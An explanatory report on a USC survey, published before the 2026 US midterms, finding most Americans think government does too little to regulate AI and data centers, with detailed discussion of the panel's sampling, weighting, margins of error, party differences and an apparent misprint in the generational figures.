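# The USC survey on AI and data center regulation before the 2026 US midterms

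## What is the USC survey, and what was happening when it appeared?

The USC survey is a national opinion poll about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) and data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI. The University of Southern California (USC) polled 2,980 Americans in October 2026 and published the results on November 2, the day before the US midterm elections. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (2026), reports that 76% of Americans think the government does too little to regulate AI, and 78% think it does too little to regulate data centers. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans hold these views. The survey also found that 71% do not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centers.

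### Who made the survey, and for what

Two parts of USC share credit for the survey. The Center for Climate Journalism and Communication, part of USC Annenberg, the university's school of communication and journalism, released the results. The article is on the website of the USC Schaeffer Institute for Public Policy & Government Service, which works mostly on health policy. Agsten is director of the climate center and a scholar at the Schaeffer Institute. Bruine de Bruin is a professor of public policy, psychology and behavioral science, and director of research with the institute's Center for Civic Society. The respondents came from the Understanding America Study, a standing USC panel.

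USC ran the survey for *Electric Futures*, its podcast about the move to cleaner energy. The USC Annenberg Center for Climate Journalism and Communication released the first episode of the podcast's fourth season, *AI, Data Centers, and Trust*, on November 2, the same day the survey results came out.

The season before it, *The Data Center Next Door*, came out in April 2026 and focused on the Imperial Valley in Southern California. Lawsuits had stalled plans to extract lithium there, and developers had proposed one of the largest data centers in the country, which might use the valley's geothermal energy. In its press release for that season, the USC Annenberg Center for Climate Journalism and Communication (2026) listed interviewees including a county supervisor, the founder of a local activist group, the president of California's utilities commission and a candidate for governor. The finale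 covered hostility to data centers across the country. In its episode notes for *Electric Futures*, the center asked whether people were pushing back against what powers AI or "something else."

A survey about trust is a natural next step from there, and that origin shows in how Agsten and Bruine de Bruin presented the results. Their subtitle is about distrust of Big Tech rather than regulation, and one of their two charts is also about trust. They close by promising that experts will discuss "these and other findings" on the podcast, so the article covers only a selection of the findings, chosen by people with a new season to launch (Agsten was executive producer of season 3). The center's stated purpose is to help journalists and other communicators tell stories about climate change, and season 3 had dwelt on the downsides of data centers, namely higher bills, environmental damage and the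 spread of AI itself. None of this is a reason to think the percentages are wrong, but somebody chose which ones to lead with, and "want more regulation" in the headline is a paraphrase of "the government is doing too little."

USC's Office of the Provost funded the podcast "and associated research" at the time of season 3, with help from the university's engineering school. The climate center has outside donors, and the best known is Bloomberg Philanthropies.

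The name "Annenberg" can also cause confusion, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center is part of the University of Pennsylvania, not USC. It too polls Americans about data centers and has a program in climate communication. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Rozansky, 2026), published that August, refers to the Pennsylvania center's polling. That polling, here called the Penn survey, is separate and had its own respondents. Its headline result concerned opposition to a data center in one's own area. A person can feel such opposition without wanting new rules, or want new rules without feeling it.

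### What data centers are, and why people fight over them

The United States has thousands of data centers, and most attracted little attention for decades. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, distinguish these smaller, conventional facilities from the much larger "hyperscale" ones that companies are building to meet AI's demand for processing. Virginia and Texas have the most in operation. About 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but developers plan most new ones for rural areas, according to a Pew Research Center analysis that Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite.

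Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together expected to put more than $700 billion into US data centers in 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. Two years earlier, Levy noted, few people had heard of a data center.

The most common complaint about data centers is their electricity use. A large data center draws power around the clock, and a utility may have to build new plants and lines to serve it. If the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, households help pay for a facility they may not want. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), from the Office of the Texas Governor, reports that in August the Texas grid operator was considering requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand, over five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests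 were for data centers. Some of these projects may never be built, and the audit was partly meant to verify them.

Water use is another concern. Computers turn nearly all the power they use into heat, and many data centers use water to carry it away. An essay by the USC Annenberg Center for Climate Journalism and Communication explains that this puts a heavy load on the municipal supply in some places. The fight is sharpest where water is already short. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter, an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells to supply it with millions of gallons, and farmers and ranchers worried about their own water rights. Levy describes an alliance between conservative farming communities and left-leaning environmentalists, there and elsewhere, that would have looked odd a few years ago.

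Opponents also object to noise and the loss of farmland. The two sides disagree about jobs. President Trump calls the jobs "enormous," and the building trades unions agree. Their members build the data centers and often defend them at council meetings. Opponents complain of a lack of jobs. Both can be right, since construction takes many workers for a few years and a finished data center generally needs few.

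Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that data centers have become a stand-in for wider fears about AI, lost jobs and the power of technology billionaires, because they are easier to oppose than AI itself. Ordinary people have almost no way to stop a technology company from releasing an AI product, but a data center needs local permits and has to meet environmental rules, so a town can fight one and win. The argument is plausible and fits the USC survey, whose figures for AI and for data centers are only two points apart. However, the article is commentary and does not test the argument. The same two figures would also appear if people had separate grievances about each, or if they thought that government is too soft on technology companies in general.

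Public opinion seems to have turned against data centers quickly. Brookings cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which 44% supported building them and 42% opposed it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey the next year, 64% did not think building them "at a rapid rate" was a good thing, and only 14% were willing to live close to one. The size of the shift is uncertain because the questions differ, and someone can favor data centers but dislike the pace of building. There is little doubt about the direction.

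### What governments were doing by October 2026

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report opinions about what "the government" does, without separating the federal government from the states. That distinction mattered a lot in October 2026 because the two were pursuing conflicting policies.

President Trump was the industry's most prominent supporter. He said in August that a mayor or governor with a chance at a big data center should "absolutely want it," but conceded that data centers needed "a little public relations help." His administration saw data center construction as vital to beating China in AI, and was helping companies build the centers and connect them to power plants and high-voltage lines. But politicians of both parties were backing away from the subject.

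The administration had spent much of the year trying to limit state regulation of AI. WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan* reports that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, and that Trump signed an executive order intended to rein in the resulting laws. The states had written rules on child safety, transparency and whistleblower protection. White House advisers called such laws a burden on innovation and argued that only Congress could give companies certainty, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

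The White House sent Congress a blueprint for a federal AI framework in March, but months later no framework had made it out of committee in either chamber, The Center Square reported. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed one of the drafts, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued for a national framework and said Washington was getting closer to passing one "every day."

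The most serious attempt at legislation came in September. Members of Congress were already alarmed by a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, which had grown out of a test by OpenAI. Then a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI developer, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes how three senators, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, began negotiating a safety bill. Even OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements. The senators' draft would have put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

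By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. The Senate was in its last week of work before the midterms, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described only one step as plausible in that time, a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs. The administration did have a voluntary security framework for advanced models. It had described the framework to a handful of technology companies in August, but in September more than two dozen advocates from left and right were still asking it to make the details public.

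So respondents who thought in October that the federal government was doing too little about AI were judging a voluntary scheme and unfinished bills. California had gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed two laws. One requires the state to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models (the most advanced ones), and the other sets up a register of AI auditors, which the state has until January 2029 to open.

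States had begun to resist data centers. Legislators around the country had filed more than 300 data center bills, according to Linklaters (2026). Some governors had halted sales tax exemptions for new projects, and several states were trying to make data centers pay for their own power supply or limit their water use.

On July 14 New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average consumption of 40,000 homes. It was the country's first statewide moratorium and came a month after the legislature passed its own one-year moratorium, King (2026) reported in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*. The state was to use the year to write standards. Smaller facilities and projects that already held all their permits could go ahead, Quartz (2026) noted. Trump criticized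 the order despite these limits.

Texas is the more surprising case because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but reversed course over one summer while running for reelection. In June, he told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. An audit followed on August 3, and every project had to pass it before connecting to the grid. On September 21, Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were complete. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this sequence.

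It is debatable how much of a pause this was. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the August order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted legislation instead (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In October, while the USC survey was under way, the advocacy group Public Citizen identified more than a dozen data center plans still advancing through the permit process. At least six had, after the September order, received stormwater permits, which builders need before they can clear land. The agency answered that it was complying and had suspended those six permits, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. Two weeks after the election, Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that the agency had resumed reviewing data center permits.

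## How was the survey done, and how precise are its numbers?

The 2,980 respondents belong to the Understanding America Study, a panel of US residents who regularly answer online surveys for small payments. USC's Center for Economic and Social Research has run it since 2014, and outside researchers can pay to put questions to its members. It is a probability panel, meaning that staff invite people at random. Nobody can volunteer, according to the study's website.

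### How people join the panel

The Understanding America Study recruits its members mostly by mail. Its *Sample Composition* page describes the current procedure, which dates from 2022. Staff buy the postal service's list of addresses from a vendor, and an algorithm selects some of them. Each selected household gets a postcard and, a week later, a package containing $5 in cash and a promise of $15 to someone who completes a ten-minute survey, online or on paper. Households that don't respond get a second package, then a reminder, then a last-chance letter. People who agree to take more surveys earn $20 and become members when they complete a first questionnaire about their household. Those who agree but never log in eventually get an offer of $40 by mail. Other adults in the home can join too.

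The panel lends a tablet and an internet connection to people who have neither, in return for completing at least one survey a month. Including them is especially important in a survey about AI, because a sample without offline people would lean toward those who use AI. *An Introduction to the Understanding America Study Internet Panel* (Alattar, Rogofsky and Messel, 2018) cites figures showing that 66% of Americans aged 65 or older used the internet in 2018, compared with 98% of those under 30.

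The first batch of addresses was a simple random sample. Alattar and colleagues explain that for later batches, the algorithm compared the panel with the US population and made ZIP codes more likely to be selected if their residents would fill the gaps. For instance, if the panel had too few women with a high school diploma, ZIP codes with many such women became more likely to be selected. Every ZIP code kept some chance of selection, and addresses within each selected ZIP code were chosen at random.

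The Understanding America Study panel has about 15,000 members by its own count, including 3,500 extra Californians and almost 700 teenagers. Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, count about 14,000 adults and expect the panel to reach 20,000 by 2028. In its brochure *Understanding America Study* (2024), the USC Center for Economic and Social Research had set a target of 20,000 for 2025.

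About a fifth of the panel's adult members answered the USC survey. The article does not give a completion rate, but USC probably invited only some of them. According to the brochure, 70 to 80% of those invited usually take part, so 2,980 responses would require about 3,700 to 4,300 invitations. Researchers also pay per respondent, and at the brochure's prices a ten-minute survey of this size would cost about $79,000. If USC instead invited everyone, about four in five did not respond, which would be very unusual for this panel and a reason to trust the results less.

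Many online polls use opt-in panels, whose members chose to sign up. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to resemble the country in age or education, but they cannot know how likely any given person was to be included, which they need to know to calculate the usual margin of error. Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy that surveyed 1,033 registered voters about technology in June, acknowledged that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" to its sample. USC's panel has an advantage here, although most of the people it invites decline.

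### How weighting works

Some people are more likely than others to accept the invitation, so the staff correct the balance by giving some respondents more weight. The Understanding America Study calculates weights separately for each survey, in two steps. Base weights correct for the unequal chances of being invited that the address algorithm created. A procedure called raking then adjusts the weights so that the respondents match Census Bureau figures. The program adjusts the weights until men and women have the right shares, then does the same for race, which slightly changes the gender shares, and repeats the cycle until every characteristic matches.

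The corrections can be large. Alattar and colleagues reported that in 2017 Hispanic people made up 7.1% of the panel's main national sample but 15.8% of US adults, so each Hispanic member had to count a little more than twice. The panel has since recruited extra Hispanic members, but it still has too few people with little formal education. *An online population-representative longitudinal cognitive dataset from the Understanding America Study* (Gatz, Darling and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,526 adults who had taken the panel's cognitive tests since 2014. Only 22.6% of them had no education beyond high school, compared with about 41% of adults in the 2016 census figures, and 59.5% were women.

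The most recent procedure in the Understanding America Study's *UAS Weighting Archive* weights respondents by gender, race and ethnicity, age, education and region, with separate shares for California and Los Angeles County because the panel has many members there. It does not use political party or past vote. The archive covers past procedures, so the variables may have changed by October 2026. Some other pollsters do adjust for politics, including AP-NORC, whose *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the 2024 presidential vote among its weighting variables.

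If Democrats answer surveys more readily than Republicans of the same age, race and education, weights like these will not correct the imbalance. The effect on the headline figure would be small, however. Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to think the government does too little to regulate AI (86% and 68%), so replacing five Republicans in every hundred respondents with Democrats would raise the national figure by only 0.9 points. USC may also have asked for custom weights, which the panel's staff can supply, but the article does not discuss weighting.

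### What the article leaves out

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin wrote a short article for general readers. Its text does not give the exact wording of the questions, the answer options, the margin of error, the number of people in each subgroup, or field dates more specific than "October".

The answer options could make a big difference. "Too little" suggests that respondents could also choose "too much" and something like "the right amount," and perhaps "don't know." If 10% said they did not know and USC left them out of the calculation, 76% of those with an opinion would be only 68% of all respondents. "Do not trust at all" is presumably the bottom of a scale, and it matters whether the next step up was "a little" or "somewhat." It would also help to know whether USC explained what a data center is, since few people had heard of data centers two years earlier.

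The Understanding America Study often makes this material public. It posts questionnaires on numbered pages, such as the one for UAS743, the caregiver survey that Monin and colleagues used. The article gives no such number for the October survey, and web searches in early December 2026 found no page for it. One may still appear, since researchers who pay for a survey can arrange a limited embargo, after which registered users can download the data. The center that runs the panel also belongs to a transparency program of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, according to the study's *Data Management Policies and Services* page.

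Comparable surveys have disclosed more. The Penn survey's topline report, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives field dates, sample sizes and the full distribution of answers by party, age and AI use. *Older Age Is Associated with Fewer Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, a study on extreme weather that used USC's panel, reports that its survey ran from May 1 to May 31, 2024, and went to all 14,588 active panel members, of whom 9,880 (67.7%) completed it.

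The article also appears to contain an error that a table of results would clear up. It says 75% of Gen Z and Millennials and 77% of older generations think the government does too little about data centers, but it gives a national figure of 78%, which should normally fall between the two. The article gives 79% for older generations on AI, and the figures would be consistent if the 77% and 79% were swapped.

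### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample will differ somewhat from the country by luck. The margin of error measures how much. For a percentage from a simple random sample, the usual formula is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a miss. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a range wide enough to catch the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. With p = 0.76 and n = 2,980, the standard error is 0.0078 and the margin is about ±1.5 percentage points.

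That margin of error is too small for a weighted survey. Giving one person's answer double weight adds no information, but it doubles the effect of having happened to pick that person. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate, and the margin of error grows by the square root of that factor. A common approximation of the design effect divides the average of the squared weights by the square of the average weight. For example, if half the respondents had a weight of 0.5 and half had 1.5, the design effect would be 1.25.

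If the USC survey has a design effect of 2, its 2,980 respondents give the same precision as 1,490 unweighted ones, and the margin on the 76% is about ±2.2 points. A design effect of 2 is probably a little high. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reported 1.81 for a survey of 1,144 people on its own probability panel. Pew Research Center (2026) gave a margin of ±1.4 points for its survey of 8,512 adults about data centers, which implies a design effect of about 1.7.

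Comparing two groups takes a different formula, because both figures are uncertain:

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

Calculating the margins of error for gaps between subgroups requires the subgroup sizes, which are missing. The table below uses invented sizes, so its margins are illustrative, not the survey's actual margins. Each gap is a difference in the share who think the government does too little to regulate AI.

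| Comparison | Gap in points | Assumed size of each group | Simple margin | Margin with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (86%) and Republicans (68%) | 18 | 1,000 | ±3.6 | ±5.1 |
| The same, with smaller groups | 18 | 500 | ±5.1 | ±7.2 |
| West (80%) and South (73%) | 7 | 745 | ±4.3 | ±6.1 |
| Weekly AI users (77%) and daily users (73%) | 4 | 596 | ±4.9 | ±6.9 |

The party gap is larger than the margin of error under any reasonable assumption. Even with a design effect of 2, the margin would match the gap only if each group had about 80 people. A thousand people per group is also a fair guess. If Democrats, Republicans and everyone else had each made up a third of the weighted sample, the national figures would have been about 75% for AI and 77% for data centers. The published figures are a point higher, so Democrats probably made up somewhat more than a third.

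The smaller gaps are less certain. The difference between West and South is barely larger than the wider margin of error, and the one between weekly and daily AI users could easily be due to chance.

Neither formula applies to the two-point gap between AI (76%) and data centers (78%), because the same people presumably answered both questions. The margin of error on the gap depends on how many people answered the two differently. With a design effect of 2, it would be about ±1.6 points if 10% did and about ±2.3 if 20% did. Without the data, it is best to treat the two figures as equal.

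### Errors the formula does not cover

The margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. It doesn't account for slanted questions, or for differences in views between people who took part and people who declined.

Most people invited to join the panel decline. Alattar and colleagues put its recruitment rate at 15 to 20% in 2018. A later paper, *Shedding light on participant selection bias in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) studies*, reports that about 12% of those invited become members. If three-quarters of members answer a given survey, about 9% of the people invited to the panel take part, and fewer after dropouts. Such a low rate is ordinary for a probability panel, and NORC's equivalent figure was 7.7%.

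Some members also leave the panel. Saw and Kapteyn (2025), in *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context as predictors*, report that 13% of the first recruits dropped out within a year and another 8% in the second, and that losses have risen for later batches. (Kapteyn directs the center that runs the panel.) They followed 5,891 members through 28 surveys about COVID-19 and 3,597 members aged 50 or older through 52 monthly surveys about life events. Conscientious people were less likely to miss surveys, and personality often predicted participation better than demographics did. Some of the personality effects in the COVID-19 study faded when Saw and Kapteyn looked only at people aged 50 or older. Nobody seems to have checked whether conscientious people favor regulation more than others do. If they do, the USC figures for support are a bit too high, because the panel's weights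 do not adjust for personality.

A survey's topic can also attract respondents. Each invitation includes a one-sentence description of the survey. If this one mentioned AI or data centers, members with a grievance about either may have been more likely to take part, although the payment gives other members a reason to answer.

Only strong selection of this kind would overturn the main result. For the true national figure on AI to be 50%, people who think the government does too little would have to be about three times as likely to take part as people who do not (76 ÷ 24 is about 3.2). Among Republicans, they would have to be about twice as likely. Selection that strong seems unlikely in a panel that recruits people for surveys on many topics, from retirement to memory. An error of a few points is plausible, though, and could be larger than the margin of error.

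Long-serving members are another possible problem, because people who are often asked about public affairs might start to pay more attention to them. At one or two surveys a month, someone who joined in 2016 may have completed well over a hundred. *National Survey Indicates that Individual Vaccination Decisions Respond Positively*, an early study on this panel, found "no strong evidence" in earlier research that repeated surveys change people's answers. That is mildly reassuring, but the study's own survey took place in 2014, when the panel was in its first year and had no long-serving members.

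Careless answers are harder to rule out. AP-NORC discarded 83 interviews from its July survey because people had skipped at least half the questions, rushed, or given the same answer to every item in every grid. The USC Center for Economic and Social Research builds its checks into the questionnaire and generally doesn't clean the data afterward, though the researchers who commission a survey can. If the USC questions about AI and data centers were next to each other in a grid, some people will have ticked the same column twice without much thought, which would help explain why the two results are so close.

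The wording of the questions is the biggest unknown. More people would probably support regulation if a question first mentioned rising electricity bills than if it first mentioned jobs or competition with China, and the difference could be far more than two points. There is no sign that USC worded its questions in either way, but readers would need the questionnaire to know what respondents were asked.

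## What did Americans say about regulation, and how did the parties differ?

However the questions were worded, most people in every group that USC reported on think the government does too little to regulate AI and data centers. The shares range from 68% of Republicans on AI to 88% of Democrats on data centers. The table lists all the results on regulation that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin published.

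| Group | Too little on AI | Too little on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 76% | 78% |
| Democrats | 86% | 88% |
| Independents and others | 72% | 73% |
| Republicans | 68% | 69% |
| Daily AI users | 73% | 73% |
| Weekly AI users | 77% | not stated |
| Monthly AI users | 78% | not stated |
| Less frequent AI users | 84% | not stated |
| Non-users | 76% | not stated |
| Gen Z and Millennials | 74% | 75% |
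| Older generations (as printed) | 79% | 77% |
| Northeast | 77% | "similar" |
| Midwest | 75% | "similar" |
| South | 73% | "similar" |
| West | 80% | "similar" |

The article gives only one figure for each group that uses AI less than daily, and it is unclear which question that figure belongs to. When averaged, these figures fit the national result for AI better than the one for data centers, so the table lists them under AI. The arithmetic below shows why the row for older generations probably contains an error.

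The table doesn't show how many people answered "too little" to both questions. If the same people answered both, at least 54% of Americans must have done so, because 76 and 78 add up to 54 more than 100, and at most 76% could have. For Republicans, the range is 37% to 68%. The true figures are probably near the top of each range, since people who think one of these industries is regulated too little are likely to think the same of the other. Still, the published numbers don't strictly prove that most Republicans want more done about both.

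### How far the parties agree

Among Republicans, 68% say there is "too little" regulation, so the national majority does not depend on Democrats.

The parties differ in degree, by 18 points on AI and 19 on data centers. On AI, 32% of Republicans did not say "too little," more than twice the 14% of Democrats who didn't. Probably few people in either group want less regulation. In the Penn survey in June and July, 22% of Americans thought the government was doing about the right amount on AI and only 8% thought it was doing too much, as Rozansky reported.

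The 18-point gap between the parties is modest by the standards of American politics. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports a July poll in which 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans believed that climate change is happening. That 37-point gap is about twice as wide, and it concerns a question of fact rather than policy.

Independents are much closer to Republicans than to Democrats. They are 4 points above Republicans and 14 below Democrats on AI, and 4 above and 15 below on data centers. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin describe the independents as "in between," which is true but a little misleading, because the Democrats are the unusual group. I would not draw strong conclusions from this, though, because the category also includes "others," and pollsters differ over where to put people who call themselves independent but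 lean toward a party. The Penn survey counts leaners with their party, which leaves a small group of independents whose answers are unstable, close to the Democrats' in March and close to the Republicans' by July.

Part of the party gap may reflect who is in the White House. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) compares two surveys that asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, under President Trump, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats.

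If opinions about the amount of regulation work the same way, some Democrats who answered "too little" in the USC survey were also expressing a view of the Trump administration, and the gap would shrink under a Democratic president. The comparison isn't exact, because a person who doubts that the government can regulate AI may therefore not want it to try. Policy also changed with the president, so Democrats may have been reacting to what the new administration did rather than to its party.

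A second possible reason is that Republicans are generally warier of regulation, and their leaders were arguing against it. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes both parties' House leaders in mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, called on the leading AI companies to regulate themselves and warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately." Two weeks later, Trump met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

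USC polled Americans the following month, and about two-thirds of Republicans said the government was doing too little. This share was lower than the Democratic share but more surprising, because Republican leaders had recently recommended self-regulation. These voters had not necessarily turned against Trump on the issue. Some may not have heard about the meeting, and others may have blamed Congress or their state.

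Republicans and Democrats worry about somewhat different things. In the October poll that ABC News describes, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. But 66% of Democrats saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans, and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. Republicans were about evenly split on whether AI is good or bad for society, while 63% of Democrats called it bad. On these figures, Democrats typically have more reasons than Republicans to want regulation.

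The party gap would probably have been wider if USC had asked about politicians by name. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes an earlier round of the Penn survey, from February and March, in which respondents judged whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 24% of all respondents thought she would have done about the same, more than on any other issue. Americans are less divided over AI than over immigration or inflation, but many still take their party's side when asked to choose between candidates.

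### AI users and non-users

In the USC survey, the less often AI users used it, the more likely they were to say the government regulates AI "too little." The share rose from 73% among daily users to 84% among people who use AI less than once a month, but was 76% among people who never use it.

General pessimism about AI was lower among people who used it more. In the summer round of the Penn survey, 54% of non-users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Rozansky notes that the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and several other characteristics. In the USC survey, however, non-users were not the group with the highest demand for regulation, which suggests that this demand reflects more than general pessimism about AI.

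There are several possible explanations for the drop:

- Non-users may know less about AI, and so be more likely to choose a middle option or "don't know."
- Occasional users may include many people who tried a chatbot and disliked it.
- The groups probably differ in age, education and party, and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin do not report any adjustment for that.
- It could be chance, since a difference of 8 points would be within the margin of error if each group had about 300 people.

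Other polls could easily miss such a drop. For example, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups infrequent users with people who have never used AI when it compares hope and anxiety.

The figure for daily users, 73%, is only three points below the national figure, and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin write that even the heaviest users "would welcome more oversight." People who like a technology can still want rules for it. In the earlier Penn round, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected good and bad effects in equal measure and 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. Pessimism raises demand for regulation, but much of the demand comes from people who are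 not especially pessimistic.

Daily users are five points below the national figure on data centers, a slightly larger gap than on AI, perhaps because they depend on the services data centers provide. In the Penn survey, though, heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a data center in their own area (60% versus 64%).

### Regions

The regional figures on AI are close together, from 73% in the South to 80% in the West. Weighted by population, they average about 76%, which matches the national result.

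Party explains little of the 7-point gap between the South and the West on AI. The South has more Republicans, but Democrats and Republicans are only 18 points apart. For party alone to produce the gap, the South would need about 39 more Republicans and 39 fewer Democrats per hundred people than the West. The actual difference in party makeup is much smaller. The rest of the gap could be chance or something about the regions themselves.

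Demand for AI regulation is lowest in the South, and demand for data center regulation is apparently similar there. Yet the three states with the most planned data centers, Virginia, Texas and Georgia, are all in the South, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). This is weak evidence that living near data centers makes no difference, because regions are far too large to show local effects. Hatfield also reports that 89% of existing data centers are within five miles of another one. Most Southerners probably don't live near such a cluster, so any effect on those who do would disappear in the regional average.

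### A probable slip in the generation figures

The generation figures are inconsistent with the national ones (see the previous section). The two generation groups together should include every adult, so each national figure has to lie between the two groups' figures.

Suppose y is the share of adults who belong to Gen Z or the Millennials. For AI, the printed figures require

74y + 79(1 − y) = 76

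which gives y = 0.6. That is a bit high, but rounding could account for it. For data centers, they require

75y + 77(1 − y) = 78

which gives y = −0.5, and no group can make up minus half of the population. Rounding cannot rescue this one. A printed 77% could be at most just under 77.5%, while a national figure that rounds to 78% must be at least 77.5%.

Swapping the two figures for older generations, so that 77% refers to AI and 79% to data centers, gives y = 0.33 in the first equation and y = 0.25 in the second. Both are lower than the real share. Quinnipiac University (2026) counts people born from 1981 onward as Millennials or Gen Z, so the two groups cover adults up to about 45, who are a little under half of the adult population. If y is 0.46, the swapped figures average 75.6% for AI, which rounds to the published 76%, but 77.2% for data centers, which rounds to 77% rather than 78%.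 Rounding in the group figures could explain the difference, but only if both were near the top of their ranges. For instance, 75.4% and 79.4% average 77.6%.

The swap makes the numbers possible, though they still don't fit perfectly. Two other details in the article favor it. In every group with separate figures for the two questions, except older generations, the figure for data centers is a point or two higher than the one for AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin also mention AI before data centers everywhere except in this sentence, so the error could have happened if someone copied "77% and 79%" from a table in the usual order and then wrote the sentence the other way round.

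The swap is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. The national 78% is less likely to be the mistake, because the party figures are also higher for data centers than for AI. "Older generations" might mean only Generation X and the Baby Boomers, leaving out people born before 1946. But that group is about 5% of adults, and nearly all of them would have had to say "too little" to raise the average to 78%.

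Younger adults are slightly less likely than older ones to say "too little," with or without the swap. The gap is 5 points on AI and 2 points on data centers as printed, and 3 and 4 points with the swap. This result is odd because other polls find younger adults more hostile. ABC News reports that 65% of Americans under 30 call AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or older, and adults under 30 were also the most opposed to local data centers in the Penn survey. One reason could be that USC's younger group combines 20-year-olds with people in their forties, which hides any difference between them.

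### What "too little" leaves open

Saying that the government does too little shows which direction a person wants policy to move, but not who they think should act, what the rules should be, how much they care, or what they would give up to get those rules.

"The government" could mean the federal government, a state or a county. In the earlier Penn round, a bare majority (52%) wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead on AI. People seem less sure about data centers. A June memo by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026) described voters as unsure whether solutions should come from federal, state or local leaders. Counties were acting as well as states. Researchers at Caltech counted more than 50 that had banned data centers, nearly all temporarily, including 12 in Michigan and 11 in North Carolina.

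A person in one of those Michigan counties might be satisfied with the county and annoyed with Congress, but a question about "the government" allows only one answer. Someone who agrees with Trump that state AI laws are a burden could also say "too little," wanting Congress to override them with a national law. That answer would be counted the same as "too little" from someone who defends the state laws. The Caltech researchers avoided part of this problem in their own March survey of 2,187 people by asking about data center moratoria at different levels of government.

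It is also unclear what kind of rule respondents wanted. On AI, a respondent might want companies to pass independent safety tests before releasing a powerful model, or might never have heard of such tests and be thinking of scam calls that imitate a relative's voice. Others might want limits on chatbots for children, labels on fake videos, protection for workers whose jobs AI could replace, or stricter enforcement of existing laws. *Proceed with Caution*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, suggests that everyday harms are the more common concern. It found that voters worried most about threats to their families, finances and personal information, and less about the pace of AI development. The emphasis was different among Navigator's respondents in October, 44% of whom put safety and security among their top two concerns. But that category ranged from scams to AI threatening humanity,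 so it doesn't separate everyday harms from larger dangers either.

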